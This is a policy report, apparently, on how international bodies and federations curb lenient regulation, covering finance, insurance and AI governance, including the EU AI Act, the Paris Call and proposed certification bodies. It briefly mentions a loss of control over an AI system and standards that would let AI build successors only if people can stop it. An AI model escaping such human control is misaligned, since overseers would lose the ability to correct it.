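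In December 2025, the European Commission went further than the three regulators and proposed that ESMA supervise every crypto company in the EU. Most member governments wanted to limit this to significant companies. PwC Legal reports that draft proposals in the European Parliament also favoured less centralisation than the Commission did. On October 9, 2026, finance ministers agreed on a negotiating position under which only the most significant cross-border crypto companies would move to ESMA immediately, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*. They still had to negotiate the final law with Parliament.

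Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026) reported that Malta was one of about a dozen countries that had demanded safeguards for national regulators. The Commission and the European Central Bank criticised the compromise. Its supporters had reasonable arguments, since local supervisors know their markets and a small company may not justify the cost of European supervision. But a company too small to count as significant could still get a licence from a lenient regulator and serve the whole EU. A stronger coordination body is also hard to create if the governments that would lose control help design it.

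### Accreditation and shadow insurance in the United States

American states are the main regulators of insurance companies. An insurer's home state supervises its finances, and the other states where it sells policies rely heavily on that work. A weak home regulator can therefore endanger customers across the country. After several large insurers failed in the 1980s, Congress considered taking over some of the states' powers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the states' chief insurance regulators, responded by launching an accreditation programme.

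To keep its accreditation, a state has to adopt certain laws and show that its regulator has the staff and procedures to enforce them. An outside team fully reviews the regulator every five years. If a state loses accreditation, other states may refuse to rely on its financial examinations and examine its insurers themselves. An insurer that operates in 40 states could then face repeated examinations at its own expense, so it has good reason to lobby its home legislature to keep the state accredited. The penalty resembles that of FATF's grey list, except that other regulators, rather than banks, impose it.

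All 50 states now have accreditation, which is strong evidence that the programme can spread written laws. Losing accreditation was a less convincing threat to a powerful state. New York lost its accreditation in 1993 because its legislature had not passed some of the required laws, yet its insurers kept selling policies nationwide. Other states had little to gain from treating one of the country's largest and most experienced insurance regulators as incompetent.

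States also found a way to compete outside the programme's standards. In the early 2000s, new rules required life insurers to hold much larger reserves against certain policies, and insurers considered the requirements excessive. South Carolina, Vermont and other states let them set up captives, which are insurance companies that belong to the group whose risks they insure. Captives could meet looser requirements than ordinary insurers, and their accounts were usually confidential. The states wanted the jobs and tax revenue that captives would bring.

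Suppose the rules require an insurer to hold $100 million against a group of policies, but the insurer thinks $60 million is enough. It transfers the policies' risk to its captive, which holds $60 million in assets and covers the other $40 million with a bank's promise to pay if necessary. The insurer's parent company promises to repay the bank. This frees $40 million for the group to use elsewhere. If claims then reach $80 million, the bank pays the missing $20 million and the parent has to repay it. The group therefore bears a loss that an independent company would have borne in ordinary reinsurance.

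Koijen and Yogo (2016), in *Shadow Insurance*, measured how quickly this practice grew. They use the term for reinsurance with affiliated companies that are less regulated and have no credit rating, whether in American states or offshore centres such as Bermuda. The liabilities that American life insurers transferred this way rose from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. The insurers involved sold about half of the country's life insurance. They transferred 2 cents of every dollar they insured to these affiliates in 2002, and 25 cents in 2012.

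The states that hosted captives kept their accreditation because the accreditation standards for insurers operating in several states generally did not cover captives. The states had agreed on how much an insurer must hold but not on what it could do with a captive, so competition shifted to the rules on captives, as it shifts from an agreed rule to another in Acharya's banking model.

It is less clear whether this left policyholders worse off. Koijen and Yogo found that shadow insurance lowers the cost of selling policies, which can mean lower prices, but also makes insurers riskier than their official figures show. If the reserve rules were excessive, some of the leniency corrected a mistake. The secrecy is harder to defend, because it prevented customers and regulators in other states from judging the risk.

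In June 2013, New York's regulator reported that its investigation had found at least $48 billion of shadow insurance among insurers based in the state and their affiliates. It called for a national moratorium on new arrangements, but the other states did not agree to one. In December 2014, the NAIC instead limited the assets that could back new arrangements for the policies most affected, and left existing arrangements in place. It later added similar limits to its accreditation standards. The network responded to competition among its members only after the practice had grown for a decade, and the states that had won business through it kept most of that business.

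Life insurers have since moved large amounts of risk to Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which are outside the NAIC's membership. They did so partly because of taxes and investment rules, so the tighter rules on captives don't fully explain the move. An AI body that accredited national regulators would have the same difficulty deciding what to cover. If it checked only how they supervise the release of models, a country could keep its accreditation while leaving the internal use of models unregulated.

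### Peer review without penalties at the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which produced the 1988 capital accord, brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its standards have no legal force. Since 2012 the Committee has checked whether members' rules match its standards and published the results, using four grades that range from compliant to non-compliant. It cannot fine members or exclude their banks from foreign markets.

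The reviews have led to some changes. China and Switzerland, for example, amended their rules while reviewers were assessing them in 2013, and both received the top grade. Correcting a technical difference before publication takes a government little effort, and a good grade may reassure foreign supervisors and investors.

The EU reacted differently when the criticism concerned something it valued. In December 2014, the Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. One reason was that the EU did not require banks to hold capital against a certain risk on derivatives if the customer was a government, a pension fund or an ordinary company. The EU had created this exemption to keep such contracts cheap for those customers, and it kept the exemption when it revised its banking law ten years later. The EU knew that others disapproved, but no penalty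 followed, and large European banks continued to operate around the world.

The last part of the Basel III reforms, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, was a harder test. Members agreed on it in December 2017. It includes a limit on how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. If a bank's risk is €100 billion under the standard method and €60 billion under its own models, the bank must eventually base its capital requirement on at least €72.5 billion. Members were to apply the reforms from January 2022, but the Committee postponed the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The United States, the EU and Britain all missed the new date.

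American regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and expected it to raise capital requirements for large banks by about 16% overall. Banks campaigned hard against the plan. In September 2024, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, outlined a weaker version that would raise requirements for the largest banks by about 9%. Neither version had become a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

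Other members cited the American delay to justify their own. On January 17, 2025, Britain's bank regulator postponed the reforms again, from January 2026 to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American timing as well as competitiveness and growth. The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but delayed the part on banks' trading activities, first to 2026 and then to 2027. The European Commission said European banks needed a level playing field with foreign competitors, and by its second postponement it could point to American uncertainty and the British delay.

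The American delay may not fully explain the British and European ones. European banks had lobbied for relief anyway, and the EU had added long transition periods to its law before the American plan collapsed. But the British and European authorities openly cited the United States when they did not have to, which suggests they considered another member's delay a respectable reason for their own. This was not a complete race to the bottom, since the EU put most of the reforms into force without waiting for the Americans.

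The Committee's governing body repeatedly urged members to apply the reforms in full and as soon as possible. It could easily detect delays because members announced them. Britain and the EU responded by relaxing some of their own rules. In the repeated game, the threat of such a response keeps governments strict, but here it put little pressure on the United States, whose banks were hardly worse off if their European competitors also held less capital.

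EU banking legislation had even provided for such a response, by letting the Commission postpone or soften the rules on trading activities if other major jurisdictions fail to apply theirs. A similar clause in an AI agreement could make governments more willing to sign, because none would have to remain strict alone. But if one large member waived or postponed a test, the clause could also give all the others a legal reason to do the same.

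## The record of AI coordination bodies so far

No AI coordination body appears to have penalized a government for relaxing its oversight of developers. Most cannot, because they depend on voluntary cooperation. The EU has stronger powers, but many of the duties it would enforce do not start until December 2027. The clearest attempt to change a government's AI rules by threatening a penalty comes from the United States, where the federal government has pressured states with strict rules rather than those with lenient ones.

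| Body | Function | Members | Power over a lenient member |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Board | Advises on applying the AI Act consistently | One representative from each EU country | Opinions and recommendations only |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and supports national authorities | Part of the European Commission | Can act against model developers directly |
| International network of AI testing institutes | Compares testing methods and runs joint tests | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan | None |
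| Global Privacy Assembly's enforcement group | Shares information and strategies | Privacy regulators, 61 of which backed a statement in February 2026 | None |
| Paris Call | Promotes common evaluations and incident alerts | Six governments and ten companies at its launch | None |
| G20 | Agrees on broad principles | Large economies, including the US and China | None |
| US federal government | Sets national policy | Has authority over 50 states | Lawsuits and funding conditions, so far aimed at strict states |

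### How the EU can work around a lenient authority

The AI Act divides enforcement by type of system. National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, only advises these authorities. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models and helps national authorities work together.

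The Act does not give a company one lead authority for its high-risk systems, as the GDPR does for cross-border privacy cases. An authority can act against a system on its own market even if the developer's home authority has done nothing. Suppose a hiring system rejects qualified applicants because of a fault, and the developer's home authority ignores complaints. If German employers also use the system, the case could go as follows:

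1. The German authority evaluates the system and orders the developer to correct or withdraw it.
2. It informs the Commission and the other member states if the problem extends beyond Germany.
3. If the developer does not comply, Germany restricts or bans the system on its own market.
4. The Commission and the other countries' authorities normally have three months to object.
5. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the German measure is justified. If it is, or if nobody objects, the other member states must restrict the system too.

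Under the EU procedure, host regulators do not have to wait for a lenient home regulator to finish an investigation. The home government pays no fine, but it can no longer promise the developer protection from regulators elsewhere in the EU. A host regulator still has to discover the fault, and the procedure offers little help with systems that are not yet on the market. Regulators have also had few chances to use it, since most duties for high-risk systems have not started.

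The Commission can also sue a member state that fails to apply EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice can impose a financial penalty, but such cases usually take years. Several governments were late in setting up their AI authorities, and the postponement of the high-risk duties did not penalize them.

General-purpose models are different because the Commission alone can enforce the Act's duties on their developers, and it has given this work to the AI Office. Neither Ireland nor any other member state can therefore attract a model developer by promising lenient enforcement of those duties. Because the AI Office can also request information and evaluate models itself, it avoids the problem in Carletti and colleagues' theoretical model, in which local supervisors stop looking for risks because they disagree with the central supervisor's decisions.

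The amendment that took effect in July 2026 extended this approach to many products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. National authorities keep responsibility in some areas, including law enforcement and finance. Member states can still compete over taxes, building permits, supervision of other high-risk systems and enforcement of privacy law.

Central enforcement ends competition between national authorities, but it does not guarantee strictness, because a developer or a foreign government can concentrate its pressure on the Commission. Business Standard reports that the Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease digital rules that large American technology companies oppose. If the Commission gave in, no national authority could enforce the model duties in its place.

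### Competition among AI sandboxes

EU countries can still compete through their regulatory sandboxes. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, examined how the 27 member states were preparing for them in June 2025. Spain was already running a pilot, which had received 44 applications and selected 12 projects, including a facial recognition system and a tool for assessing credit risk.

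Ahern expects sandboxes to compete for companies through their entry criteria, decision speed and flexibility. Governments also hope that opening a sandbox early will make their country an attractive place to launch an AI business. Some of this competition could be healthy, because a company may prefer a sandbox for its expert staff rather than its leniency.

Sandboxes offer only limited leniency. Supervisors cannot relax the law for most participants, and completing a sandbox does not create a legal presumption that a system complies with the Act. Participants also remain liable if their tests harm someone. However, authorities cannot fine a participant for breaching the Act if it follows its agreed plan and the supervisor's guidance in good faith. A supervisor could therefore help a company by approving an undemanding plan or interpreting a vague requirement generously.

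The EU wants every member state to recognise participation in any national sandbox and give it the same legal effect. This spares companies from repeating the process in several countries, but also makes a lenient sandbox more valuable, much as passporting did for Malta's crypto licences. Ahern therefore wants the Commission and the AI Board to set common expectations before national practices diverge.

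National authorities must tell the AI Office when they suspend a test because of serious risks. The Office therefore learns what stricter supervisors are doing, but it receives no notice when a supervisor overlooks the same risks. It could compare how often each country suspends tests of similar systems. A country that never suspended one would deserve a closer look, although it might have had safer applicants.

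Ahern makes a legal argument about the risk of arbitrage and does not measure how companies choose among sandboxes. Research that Ahern cites found that venture investment in financial technology rose after countries introduced financial sandboxes. This helps explain why governments want to host sandboxes, but it does not show that companies preferred the most lenient ones.

The July 2026 amendment gave governments until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year later than the original Act required. The Commission's proposal for the amendment also included a sandbox run by the AI Office, which developers could use without depending on a country that hoped to attract them. Nobody can tell whether companies are choosing the least strict sandboxes until more are running and their operators publish comparable records.

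### Testing institutes and the Paris Call

Several governments have created institutes to test advanced AI models. In November 2024 they held the first meeting of an international network, whose founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China was not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

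The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In 2025, for example, they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human supervision, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. They also studied how the choice of method affects the results. This work is useful groundwork for a coordination body because, without agreed methods, a government accused of accepting a weak safety test could reply that its test was merely different.

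The network examines AI models but does not review whether members regulate their developers properly. The United States stayed in the network after revoking its order on safety test results in January 2025. Its institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since made voluntary agreements with developers to test for national security risks, according to National Law Review. A voluntary agreement can produce a good test, but the institute has reason to worry that a developer it criticises will refuse access to the next model.

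The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gives the network's work a larger role. French President Emmanuel Macron convened governments, companies and researchers on November 9, 2026, and some of them signed the declaration. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on the network. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

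The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Everyone agreed to improve early warnings of serious incidents, such as cyberattacks or a loss of control over an AI system.

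The repository could help expose lenient treatment. If it contained test results for every major model except one, other regulators would know to ask why. But the developer or its government might withhold the results as sensitive, and outsiders could not easily tell whether this was to protect the public or to hide a waived test. The promised alerts would come too late to prevent the first harm, though they might stop others from repeating it.

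The French president's office announced no timetable or sanctions for the Call, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with the commitments but told Global News that such declarations do not work without regulators to follow them up. The Call was less than a month old in early December 2026, so it is too soon to say whether signatories are keeping their promises.

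BetaKit lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the governments that signed, while Global News also names Japan. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States did not, although its Treasury secretary attended the meeting. The US government would therefore have no commitment under the Call to act if either company broke its promises. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. France and Canada could put more pressure on their own developers, Mistral and Cohere, but each has an economic interest in its developer's success. Canada had recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere.

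### Privacy regulators and Grok

Privacy regulators have legal powers that the testing institutes lack, including the power to investigate companies. Many belong to the Global Privacy Assembly, whose International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group coordinated a statement by 61 privacy regulators in February 2026. The regulators warned companies that creating intimate images of real people without consent can breach privacy law and is a crime in many places. The working group's co-chairs come from Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway.

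Jahangir (2026), in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes*, describes the events behind the statement. Users had made millions of sexualised images with Grok, an AI system that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Canada's privacy regulator widened an existing investigation into X and opened another into xAI. Britain's regulator opened investigations into the companies responsible for X and Grok, and Ireland's opened one over Grok.

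All of these investigations began before the statement, so it did not cause them. The working group's co-chairs presented the Canadian and British cases as evidence of coordination, and earlier conversations between regulators may have helped. But each regulator had an obvious reason to investigate, since the images were already causing public outrage. The statement's effect would have been clearer if an authority had cited the statement when reopening a complaint it had previously rejected or neglected.

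The EU has since amended the AI Act, in July 2026, to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, with compliance due by December 2. Members of the European Parliament had called for such a ban before the privacy regulators issued their statement, so the ban is also poor evidence of the regulators' influence.

The regulators promised to share information as far as their laws allow. According to the co-chairs, those laws can restrict the exchange of personal data, but regulators can discuss most of their enforcement work to some extent. Sharing information might prevent duplicated effort and help a small authority investigate a large company. It would not make a reluctant authority open a case, because the statement has no binding enforcement mechanism.

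The older case of Clearview AI shows why a company's home jurisdiction matters. Regulators in Britain, Canada, Australia and several EU countries investigated the American company, which collected photographs of people's faces from the internet. Clearview left the Canadian market, but some of its fines remain under appeal and regulators have had mixed success collecting the others. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum told Jahangir that enforcement is "virtually impossible" without help from authorities where the company is based.

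The United States, where xAI is based, has no federal privacy regulator that could join the working group. But in May 2026 Minnesota acted against the kind of images that the 61 regulators had condemned. It banned companies from providing AI tools that turn pictures of real people into sexual images, with civil penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on August 1, claiming that it violated the right to free speech, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*.

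The US Justice Department sided with xAI in the company's lawsuit over Minnesota's "nudify" ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal judge let the law stand during the lawsuit, partly because xAI had waited so long to sue, but an appeals court temporarily blocked it on October 2 (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*). The case shows that a company's home government can oppose enforcement that dozens of foreign regulators support, though courts may have good constitutional reasons to strike down a badly written ban.

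### Federal pressure on American states

The Minnesota case is part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress bar states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The year before, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a simpler measure, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, from a budget bill.

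President Trump's order of December 2025 relies instead on lawsuits and the broadband funding condition for states with "onerous" AI laws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is in charge of the money, planned to explain in March 2026 which laws counted, but postponed the guidance. Its chief of staff said the condition would affect only "a handful of states", according to *Roth* (2026) in Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats called any such condition unlawful.

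Lawmakers reacted before NTIA had defined the condition or withheld any money under it. Missouri had $900 million at stake, more than half of its broadband allocation. State senators worried about losing it if they passed a bill that would always hold a person or company liable for harm caused by AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The bill's sponsor planned to ask the White House for feedback. In Louisiana, representatives withdrew or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House opposed the bills.

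This is the best evidence from AI regulation that the threat of losing money can change what lawmakers do. Even if a Missouri senator saw only a 10% chance of losing the money, the state's expected loss would be $90 million. Uncertainty may have helped the federal government, because cautious lawmakers had to avoid any bill that might count as onerous. But the threat may become less convincing over time if nobody carries it out.

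The threat may also get credit for stopping bills that would have failed anyway. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which only 131 became law. Lawmakers who already disliked a bill could cite the broadband money as their reason for opposing it. The threat did not deter other states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite the association's request for a veto. Illinois passed its law on advanced models in July.

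By late November 2026, the federal measures had the following status:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Condition on broadband funds | States were still waiting for guidance on September 30 |
| Lawsuits against Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on the suits |
| Challenge to Minnesota's image ban | An appeals court had temporarily blocked the ban |
| Federal Trade Commission's policy on state AI laws | Proposed in July, but not a statute |
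| Act of Congress overriding state AI laws | None |

*Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that NTIA had still not issued guidance. A condition that NTIA has not yet defined is difficult for a state to satisfy or to challenge in court.

Colorado's AI law was apparently the first state AI law that the federal government tried to strike down after the order (Brenner, *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). The Justice Department argued that the law's rules on discrimination violated the constitutional right to equal protection. xAI also objected that the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was based (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026). If courts accepted this objection in a later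 case, states would find it harder to regulate products from elsewhere, and developers would gain more by moving to a lenient state.

The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy under which federal law would override state AI laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal singled out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the agency has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

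Congress could instead use federal power against lenient states. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. It would also have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Their narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July.

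In November 2026 Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. States could then add to the federal duties but could not attract developers by excusing them from those duties. A fixed national standard would also discourage such a race to the bottom, but it would stop California from going further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress that month, which improves the proposal's chances, but the president could still veto the bill.

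States also coordinate with each other, though without penalties. Since 2023, lawmakers from many states have exchanged ideas and draft bills through a working group that Connecticut senator James Maroney helped start. New York based much of its law on advanced models on California's, which made it easier for developers to comply with both. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also jointly opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws.

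According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah representative Doug Fiefia said in December 2026 that state lawmakers were working across party lines on AI safety, transparency and consumer protection. Fiefia had withdrawn a bill requiring developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but planned to bring it back. Such cooperation can spread strict rules to willing states, but it does little to deter a state that wants to attract developers with lighter rules.

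### The G20's Carolina Principles

The United States has also promoted lighter regulation abroad. In September 2026 it hosted G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where they unanimously adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). Under these principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and write new ones only for problems that current law cannot adequately address. They should also consider what society loses when regulation delays a useful technology.

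The principles encourage sandboxes and "experimental exemptions" from selected rules, provided that regulators supervise the experiments and manage the risks. A government could use this provision to defend a worthwhile trial or to justify excusing a company it wanted to attract. The principles do not explain how other members would distinguish the two cases and include no procedure for reviewing exemptions.

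Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that, before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Business Standard later described the principles as including this request, but the adopted text does not mention it. The text does advise relying on existing legal frameworks where possible, which leaves less for a new AI regulator to do.

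Canada had planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety, according to Outlook Business' *US Pushes G20 To Hold Back On New AI Regulation*. In a separate statement (G20, 2026), the ministers supported "risk-based approaches" and protecting people from risks, but also asked members to preserve national sovereignty over technology policy. The EU could endorse this language without repealing the AI Act. Two months later, Canada and France signed the Paris Call. The principles are not binding, and G20 leaders were due to consider them at their December 2026 summit.

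Governments can maintain an agreement on lighter rules more easily than one on strict rules because, in the game between two governments, each already prefers leniency and would keep its promise without the threat of a penalty. The principles may therefore change little in countries that already wanted light regulation. They could matter more in a divided government, where an economy minister who opposes a new rule can now cite an agreement that includes China, Russia and the EU.

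### What the absence of penalties shows

The network of testing institutes did not punish the United States because it has no power to penalise its members. This is not evidence that a stronger body would also fail. It is also not a reason to create one, since a powerful member might ignore the penalty or refuse to join.

The record is more relevant to the claim that sharing information is enough. Other governments knew at once that the United States had revoked its testing order, so the network could not have helped by detecting the change sooner. Publicity alone did not reverse it. But governments tend to announce relaxations they are proud of, and sharing information may work better against those they would rather hide, such as a regulator's quietly abandoned investigation. The AI networks have not reported how often they discover such cases.

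The absence of penalties is harder to interpret when a body does have power. It may mean that members behave well because they fear penalties, that nobody has noticed their leniency, or that the body is unwilling to act. By early December 2026, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models had been in force for only four months, and an investigation could easily take longer than that.

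The EU's high-risk rules should provide a better test after December 2027. If a national authority then ignores a faulty system that companies use across the EU, another authority can restrict the system and the Commission can back that decision. Researchers could record how long this takes and whether the first authority becomes stricter in its next cases. Comparing it with authorities that no one has corrected would help separate the effect of the intervention from a general improvement as regulators gain experience.

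## Proposals for an AI body that can penalise lenient jurisdictions

Outside the EU, no AI coordination body can penalise a lenient government, but several proposed ones could. In the most detailed design, the body certifies governments that regulate developers properly, and its members refuse to trade AI products and chips with uncertified countries. This could put real pressure on a mid-sized country that depends on imported chips, but it would have much less influence over the United States, which supplies much of the technology that members would have to give up. Nobody has tried any of these designs, so the case for them rests largely on analogies with finance, aviation and shipping.

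### The International AI Organization

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that borrows from FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. It would cover civilian AI, which they define as everything except systems that states build for purposes such as defence. They expect military agreements to take much longer. The IAIO would work as follows:

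1. Members agree on minimum standards for developing and releasing the most capable models.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. It could, for example, require licences for training runs above 10^24 calculations, for the companies behind them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The IAIO checks each country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them, and certifies the countries that pass.
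4. Members ban AI products if any part of the supply chain runs through an uncertified country.
5. Members can also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
6. In a stricter version, members must write these trade bans into their own law to keep their certificates.

The IAIO would certify governments instead of companies partly to protect technical secrets. International inspectors might leak what they learned about a developer's training methods, so normally only the home regulator would inspect the company. A country with too few experts could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies. This would make membership easier for small states, but a government that wanted to shield a developer would not request an inspection.

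The duty to enforce addresses a problem in the formal models, where members prefer to leave costly punishment to each other. A country that kept importing from a lenient neighbour would risk its own certificate. But the other members would then have to act against that country too, and they might hesitate if it were a large market. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key country could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

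The import ban would also be hard to apply, because companies use AI to make many ordinary products. For example, it is unclear whether a member would have to turn away a car because a supplier's engineers wrote its braking software with a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues point to timber, which certifiers trace from forest to shop, and to techniques for marking digital files. Neither method seems likely to reveal which model engineers used to write a piece of code. A workable ban would probably cover AI services and products that contain a model, but not other goods made using AI.

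Export controls have more precedents, since governments already coordinate them for missile technology, nuclear materials, chemicals and conventional arms. Under a "no undercut" policy, members do not sell to a buyer that another member has refused. Trager and colleagues also cite Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with a trade component were more likely to achieve their aims. This supports the general approach, although governments may attach trade penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

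### Whether trade law allows the bans

In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that an import ban would probably be legal under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, assuming that trade law covers AI at all. The WTO's agreements on goods and services let governments restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. A separate exception covers action that a government considers necessary for its essential security interests. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours restrictions that follow international standards, which the IAIO could provide.

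To decide whether a ban is necessary, a WTO panel would consider:

- how important the public interest is;
- how much the ban helps to protect it;
- how severely the ban restricts trade;
- whether a milder measure is reasonably available.

An import ban could be hard to defend if a milder measure would work. Suppose a company in an uncertified country exports a tool that reads X-rays. The importing country could test the tool, which would restrict trade much less than a ban. Testing would not help if the danger was that thieves could steal the underlying model from a badly guarded data centre, so a ban would be easier to defend. But the exported tool itself would not be dangerous, and Trager and colleagues say only that governments can "arguably" restrict products because of how companies made them.

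### Trager's 2026 version

Trager (2026) returned to the idea in Foreign Affairs on December 3, proposing a standards body that governments could create within months. Trager sees little hope that China and the United States will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development, and presents the body as the realistic short-term option.

Leaders or ministers would found the AI body with a declaration instead of a treaty, just as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. The new body's standards could prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and only if people can stop the process.

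The body would first read each country's published laws. It could find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents, for example, without sending inspectors. To learn what happens in practice, it would collect data from the companies that supply computing power, and leading developers would agree to share information directly. It would then certify the countries that meet the standards and identify those that do not.

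Members would trade AI technology only with countries that qualify. Besides refusing AI products from poorly regulated places, they could withhold chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. In Trager's examples, the Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print circuits on chips, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips.

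These examples show that countries without leading AI developers have some bargaining power, but they could use it for other purposes. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses the importance of chips and critical minerals, but calls for an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. A government that relies on such a partnership for its supplies may be reluctant to use the same supply chain against a partner with light regulation.

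Others besides Trager are interested in a body of this kind. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries called for international oversight of advanced models, according to the Russian-language article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international technology stability board at the time. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the scientists that the AI Act already offered enough protection.

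### A body for computing power

Governments could also start with a narrower body that oversees only computing power. The IAIO proposal includes most of the measures such a body would need. Operators of large data centres would account for the advanced chips they buy, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. An international register would record where the chips are and who owns them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material.

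In a FATF-style version, cloud companies would identify their customers and report risky activity, as banks do, and the international body would assess whether governments made them do so. Like banks, cloud companies would have a strong reason to be careful only if their own governments fined them for lapses, such as serving unlicensed developers.

The body could count chips more easily than it could detect lenient decisions. If manufacturers had shipped 50,000 advanced chips to a country whose data centre operators reported only 30,000, the body would know to ask about the other 20,000. But records of computing power can show only that a company probably trained a large model, not whether the regulator tested it or ignored a bad result. A developer that owns its data centre would also be reporting on itself, as some clients of the Isle of Man bank did under the tax rules.

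The threshold would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Trager and colleagues note that regulators may need to know about the latest algorithms to set the threshold well, and that developers will be reluctant to share them. Oversight of computing power therefore seems more useful for helping a broader body detect waivers than for replacing that body.

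### Market access through middle powers

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed in October 2026 that middle powers use their combined markets to impose safety requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They suggest India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states. To sell in these markets, a company would have to test its models before release and undergo independent audits. The countries would share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a common agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

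Their condition applies to companies, whereas the IAIO's applies to the governments that supervise those companies. An American developer could meet their condition even if the United States required nothing. As with the global minimum tax, the lenient government would face no penalty, but the company would benefit much less from its leniency.

It would also be easier to start, because host governments already have the legal power to regulate what companies sell to their residents, and they would not have to judge another state's regulator. The audits could cover a company's security and internal use of models, which a test before sale would miss. However, the developer's home government might object to foreign auditors learning about its most advanced technology.

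### The Finland-led statement

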